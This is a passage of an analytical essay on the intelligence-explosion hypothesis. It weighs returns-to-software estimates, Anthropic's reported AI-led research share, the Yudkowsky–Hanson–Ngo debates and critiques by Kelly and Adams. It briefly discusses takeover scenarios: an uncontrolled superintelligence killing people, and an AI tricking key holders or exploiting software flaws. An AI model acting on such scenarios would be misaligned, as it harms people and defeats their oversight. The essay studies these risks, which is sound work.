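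If research output is proportional to the quality of the software, we can convert $r$ into the exponent of the growth equation:

$$k = 2 - \frac{1}{r}$$

Forethought collected estimates for several kinds of software, most of them from Epoch AI:

| | $r$ | $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Learning from limited data in games | 1.6 | 1.4 |
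| Solving logic puzzles | 3.5 | 1.7 |

Most of these estimates are above the threshold, but they are very uncertain. For computer vision, $r$ could be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson thought these figures missed some kinds of progress and put $r$ at about 1 to 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had ever more computing power for their experiments, which the researchers in this scenario wouldn't have.

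That is the most careful answer so far to the question Good left open, and it corresponds to a $k$ between 0 and 1.5. With the starting values used earlier, intelligence after four years would be between 3 and infinity.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the main reason for caution, which is that the simple model assumes only thinking drives progress and so overstates the case if researchers also need computing power for experiments. Suppose each advance takes two months of thought and two months of experiments. If AI makes the thinking 100 times faster but the experiments take just as long, each advance still takes just over two months, so progress is only about twice as fast. Eth and Davidson answer that better software also makes experiments need less computing power. If training became 30 times more efficient, for example, a developer could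 train a model with ten times as much effective compute in a third of the time. Whether this would speed up experiments enough is an open question.

The threshold also matters less for safety than it might seem. If the first doubling took a month and $r$ was 0.7, each doubling would take longer than the last, but software would still improve about 30-fold within a year. A government would have only slightly more time to react to that than to the start of an explosion.

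### AI-led research at Anthropic

Some of the relevant data now exist. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate uses ratings by Anthropic's own models. In an October filing, the company said its engineers were each contributing over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

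Even if Claude did its 26 percent share of the work instantly, people would still have to do the other 74 percent, so the work would go only $1/0.74 \approx 1.35$ times as fast. At a share of 90 percent it would go ten times as fast, and at 99 percent a hundred times. So the share could rise smoothly while the speed rose slowly at first and then sharply. This supports the idea that AI research may have a threshold, though the last few percent could be the hardest to automate.

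The code figure is a poor measure of research speed. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they were before. That is a better measure, and it is far below 45. We can't determine $k$ from either figure, because Anthropic has also been adding staff and chips. Yudkowsky's Intel test would be more informative. A company could give some research teams last year's models for a few months, give others the latest ones, and compare their progress.

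### Deep learning came first

Yudkowsky's 2008 posts included a list of what he did and didn't expect, so readers can check some of his predictions. In the path to disaster that worried him most, programmers build a mind that is less intelligent than they are but works much faster. It improves itself to the level of a very smart human, and then improves much faster still. He thought it less likely that researchers would bring an AI to average human ability themselves, fairly smoothly, without the AI understanding its own workings. He accepted that this outcome would count against him to some degree if it happened.

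The less likely path is much closer to what happened. Developers got from GPT-2 to the models of 2026 mainly through more compute, more data and better training. AI systems contributed significantly to AI research only towards the end of that period. On the other hand, Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could build a machine with humanlike skill at something like biology research without making it able to learn many other jobs. That has held up well, since the leading systems are general models that can write proofs, software and essays.

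In 2021 Yudkowsky told Ngo and his own readers that his arguments about self-improvement weren't false about the situation they described, but "other things were also true and those things happened first". He said he had concentrated on the most interesting way for AI to become powerful and on his best argument against Hanson, and had missed the more boring possibility that developers would use thousands of processors on a problem and make progress. He compared this to a company that worries about serving a million users and then fails because it can't hire enough programmers to build its app.

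He also said he had always presented self-improvement as a way for an already general AI to go much further, not as the way AI would reach human level. The 2008 posts only partly support this. In them, the fastest stage starts once an AI understands AI research, but in the path he most feared, self-improvement also brings the AI to human level.

Ngo replied that the forecast had assumed, without saying so, that nothing else would break the concept or make it much less relevant. When that premise is counted as part of the argument, he said, "a correct argument about the wrong subject matter" becomes an incorrect argument. If you are 90 percent sure that self-improvement works as described, but only 50 percent sure that nothing else will transform AI first, you should be only 45 percent sure of the forecast. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that people should learn to state such premises explicitly.

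In 2021, Yudkowsky still held that a sufficiently intelligent AI would improve itself explosively if people lost control of it. Ngo argued that another surprising revolution would make such claims less reliable, even if nobody could say what the revolution would be. He was right, and his point applies to forecasts made today. Yudkowsky accepted that another revolution might well come before AGI, but he thought that expecting it to bring some particular benefit was like expecting to win the lottery because the first ball matched your ticket. A surprise could make things worse as easily as better, so Ngo's point justifies less confidence in the forecast without justifying confidence in its opposite.

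In Ngo and Yudkowsky's later conversation, Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky had made any advance predictions between 2008 and 2015 about what AI could do before it became fully general. Yudkowsky couldn't think of any and said his model didn't normally let him predict such things. He credited Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, with something like an advance prediction of what GPT-3 could do.

One of Yudkowsky's 2008 claims is still unresolved. He ruled out smooth growth in an AI's intelligence as researchers pushed it past the level of a very smart human and somewhat beyond any human. Models are now in that range in mathematics but not in many other kinds of work. If they reach it in every kind of work and progress stays smooth for years, this part of the theory will have failed.

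### Kelly on prediction without a theory

People have drawn very different conclusions from the lack of a theory. In *Without a theory of intelligence* (The Technium, 2026), the technology writer Kevin Kelly writes that we don't know what intelligence is, how to measure it, whether it is one thing or several, or how to get more of it. Kelly concludes that without a theory, "we can never predict what AI will do".

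Taken literally, this claim is too strong. Developers have forecast the training loss of large models to within a fraction of a percent with fitted curves. Kelly's comparison with steam engines also suggests that the claim is too strong. Engineers spent decades on inefficient engines before they learned that the power comes from a difference in temperature, not from high temperature alone. But in the 1770s, half a century before that theory, John Smeaton had roughly doubled the efficiency of the engines of the time by testing a model engine and changing one part at a time. He could predict fairly well how a similar engine would perform.

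What Smeaton couldn't know was the limit. According to the later theory, an engine that takes in heat at an absolute temperature $T_h$ and releases it at $T_c$ can turn at most

$$1 - \frac{T_c}{T_h}$$

of the heat into work. For steam at 150 °C (423 kelvins) and a condenser at 30 °C (303 kelvins), that is 28 percent, however clever the design. The Technium asks the equivalent question about AI: are today's language models at 1 percent of what is physically possible on their chips, or at 90 percent? Nobody knows, and it matters a great deal for an intelligence explosion. If the answer is 90 percent, better software alone can't take AI much further, whatever the value of $k$. So Kelly is right that the missing theory prevents the forecasts people most want, even though it leaves plenty of others possible.

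### Adams on hard problems

Adams, the investor, wants a strict formalism before anyone takes extreme measures against AI, such as banning whole areas of computing research. He thinks fears of superintelligence are at best not falsifiable enough to justify such steps. He also finds the theory of hard problems reassuring because it applies to machines as much as to people. He suggests using such problems to build barriers around AI, as cryptographers do in designing codes, and expects natural barriers to limit machines anyway.

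One of his examples is finding the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. With 20 cities there are already about 60 million billion routes. This problem belongs to a family of problems, called NP-complete, for which nobody has found an efficient method. Nearly all experts believe none exists, though nobody has proved it.

But this kind of hardness is about the worst case. No efficient program finds the shortest route for every possible list of cities as the lists get longer, but a typical list may still be easy, and so may finding a route that is nearly the shortest. In 2006, mathematicians announced the best possible route through 85,900 points on a computer chip. For delivery companies, a route a few percent longer than the best one is good enough.

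Another of Adams's examples, the "logic puzzles" row in Forethought's table, is deciding whether some combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. This problem is as hard as any NP-complete problem, yet it has the highest returns to research of the five. Programmers have kept finding better ways to solve the cases that come up in practice.

An AI also doesn't have to solve a problem perfectly to beat people at it. Chess, extended to boards of any size, is even harder in the worst case than finding the shortest route, but a cheap program can now beat the world champion. A problem's hardness would protect people from a machine only if the machine had to solve the problem exactly in a hard case.

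Cryptographers do create such cases deliberately, and this is the best part of Adams's argument. They need more than worst-case hardness, because a code is useless if most of its keys are easy to guess. If their assumptions are right, even a superintelligence couldn't read a well-encrypted file by thinking alone. But it could still trick someone who has the key, as human thieves often do, or exploit flaws in the surrounding software.

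It's fair of him to ask for good evidence before extreme measures such as a ban on AI research, which would have large and certain drawbacks. A vague concept can't supply that evidence alone. This is a reason to doubt the case for a ban, but it doesn't show that AI is safe, because nobody has a strict formalism showing that superintelligence would be harmless either.

### Alchemists and Fermi's nuclear pile

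Yudkowsky and Soares treat the lack of a theory of intelligence as part of the danger. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they compare today's AI to alchemy, which people practised for centuries before there was a science of chemistry. Their main argument is that people are making ever smarter machines that they don't control, and that a very smart machine out of control would kill us. They say this argument doesn't depend on whether anyone can understand intelligence.

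Real alchemists provide some support for this. Alchemists in China discovered gunpowder while looking for elixirs of immortality, and they could make it without knowing why it exploded. A text from around the ninth century warned of a mixture that had burned people's faces and a house. But most alchemical mixtures didn't explode, so an alchemist who knew nothing about a new one had no special reason to expect an explosion, even though ignorance makes accidents harder to avoid.

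Yudkowsky had given a better example in 2013. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team built the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in Chicago. Each neutron could split an atom and release more neutrons, and the reaction would grow only if each neutron led on average to more than one other. Fermi had calculated that the pile would pass this threshold between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. Before adding the 57th layer, his team put in rods that absorb neutrons. They then pulled one rod out a little at a time, and at each step the number of neutrons rose and levelled off. Before the last step, Fermi announced that this time the number wouldn't level off. It doubled every two minutes until he shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

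Anyone who had extended the earlier readings would have expected another levelling off. The margin for error was also tiny. Each neutron was producing 1.0006 new ones on average, and growth was slow only because 0.6 percent of them came out after a delay. If all of them had come out immediately, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second, too fast for anyone to react.

Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody understands thinking the way Fermi understood neutrons, so nobody could say which improvement would take an AI past such a threshold. He added that he wasn't arguing that minds must behave like uranium. A uranium pile that is too small stays safe even if its builders know nothing about physics. Our ignorance means that we would probably get no warning if a threshold existed, but we need other evidence, such as Forethought's estimates, to judge whether one does.

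### How uncertainty changes the forecast

In 2023 Scott Alexander described what he called the safe uncertainty fallacy, the argument that because a situation is too uncertain to predict, it will be fine. He was replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that the effects of AI were radically unpredictable and that people should press ahead. Alexander imagined astronomers spotting a huge alien starship on its way to Earth. Nobody would know what it was going to do, but that uncertainty would not be a reason to stop worrying.

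*Overconfident Pessimism* similarly argues that people who know little about when a technology will arrive should widen their range of dates in both directions. They can't also be sure that the technology is a long way off.

In the growth equation, greater uncertainty about $k$ makes both disappointing and extreme results more likely. Someone who is certain that $k$ is 1 expects $I$ to be 4.5 after three years. Someone less certain might give equal chances to 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Their middle forecast is still 4.5, but they also see a one in three chance of 3.1 and a one in three chance of 16. If the range widens to 0, 1 and 2, the lowest result falls to 2.5, and in the highest case $I$ becomes infinite after two years. Uncertainty also raises the average forecast, because $I$ has no upper limit in the equation but can't fall below 1 as long as the machine isn't getting worse. With values of 0.5,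 1 and 1.5, the average after three years is 7.8, compared with 4.5 when $k$ is certain to be 1.

This asymmetry depends on how far machines can improve. Suppose progress stops when $I$ reaches 10. After four years the three results are then 4, 7.4 and 10, and their average is 7.1, slightly less than the 7.4 expected by someone certain that $k$ is 1. So anyone who worries about the extreme results has to consider the ceiling as well as the exponent, and people know even less about the ceiling. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* includes such a ceiling in its forecast. In a discussion of the paper, its author agreed that the estimates had understated uncertainty about the ceiling, and that a wider range would put more probability on really dramatic explosions.

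Hanson gave a good answer to this kind of reasoning in 2008. He described a company that studies every possible model of demand for its product and finds that nearly all fall into two groups. In one group it loses the million dollars that investors put in, and in the other it soon makes billions. The company tells the investors that even a 0.1 percent chance of the second group makes it a bargain. Hanson wrote that they should be sceptical, because very few million-dollar investments ever make billions, however many imaginable models predict that they will. Similarly, few nations or species have ever grown a thousandfold or kept accelerating for long.

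So the equation can't tell us how probable each value of $k$ is. Giving three values equal chances was only an illustration, and someone who has seen many promising processes slow down could reasonably give $k = 1.5$ a probability much lower than a third. But Hanson's evidence from companies, nations and species also has a weakness, because none of them could redesign the minds that ran them. The records of software research are closer to the case in question, and they are the reason to take values of $k$ above 1 seriously.
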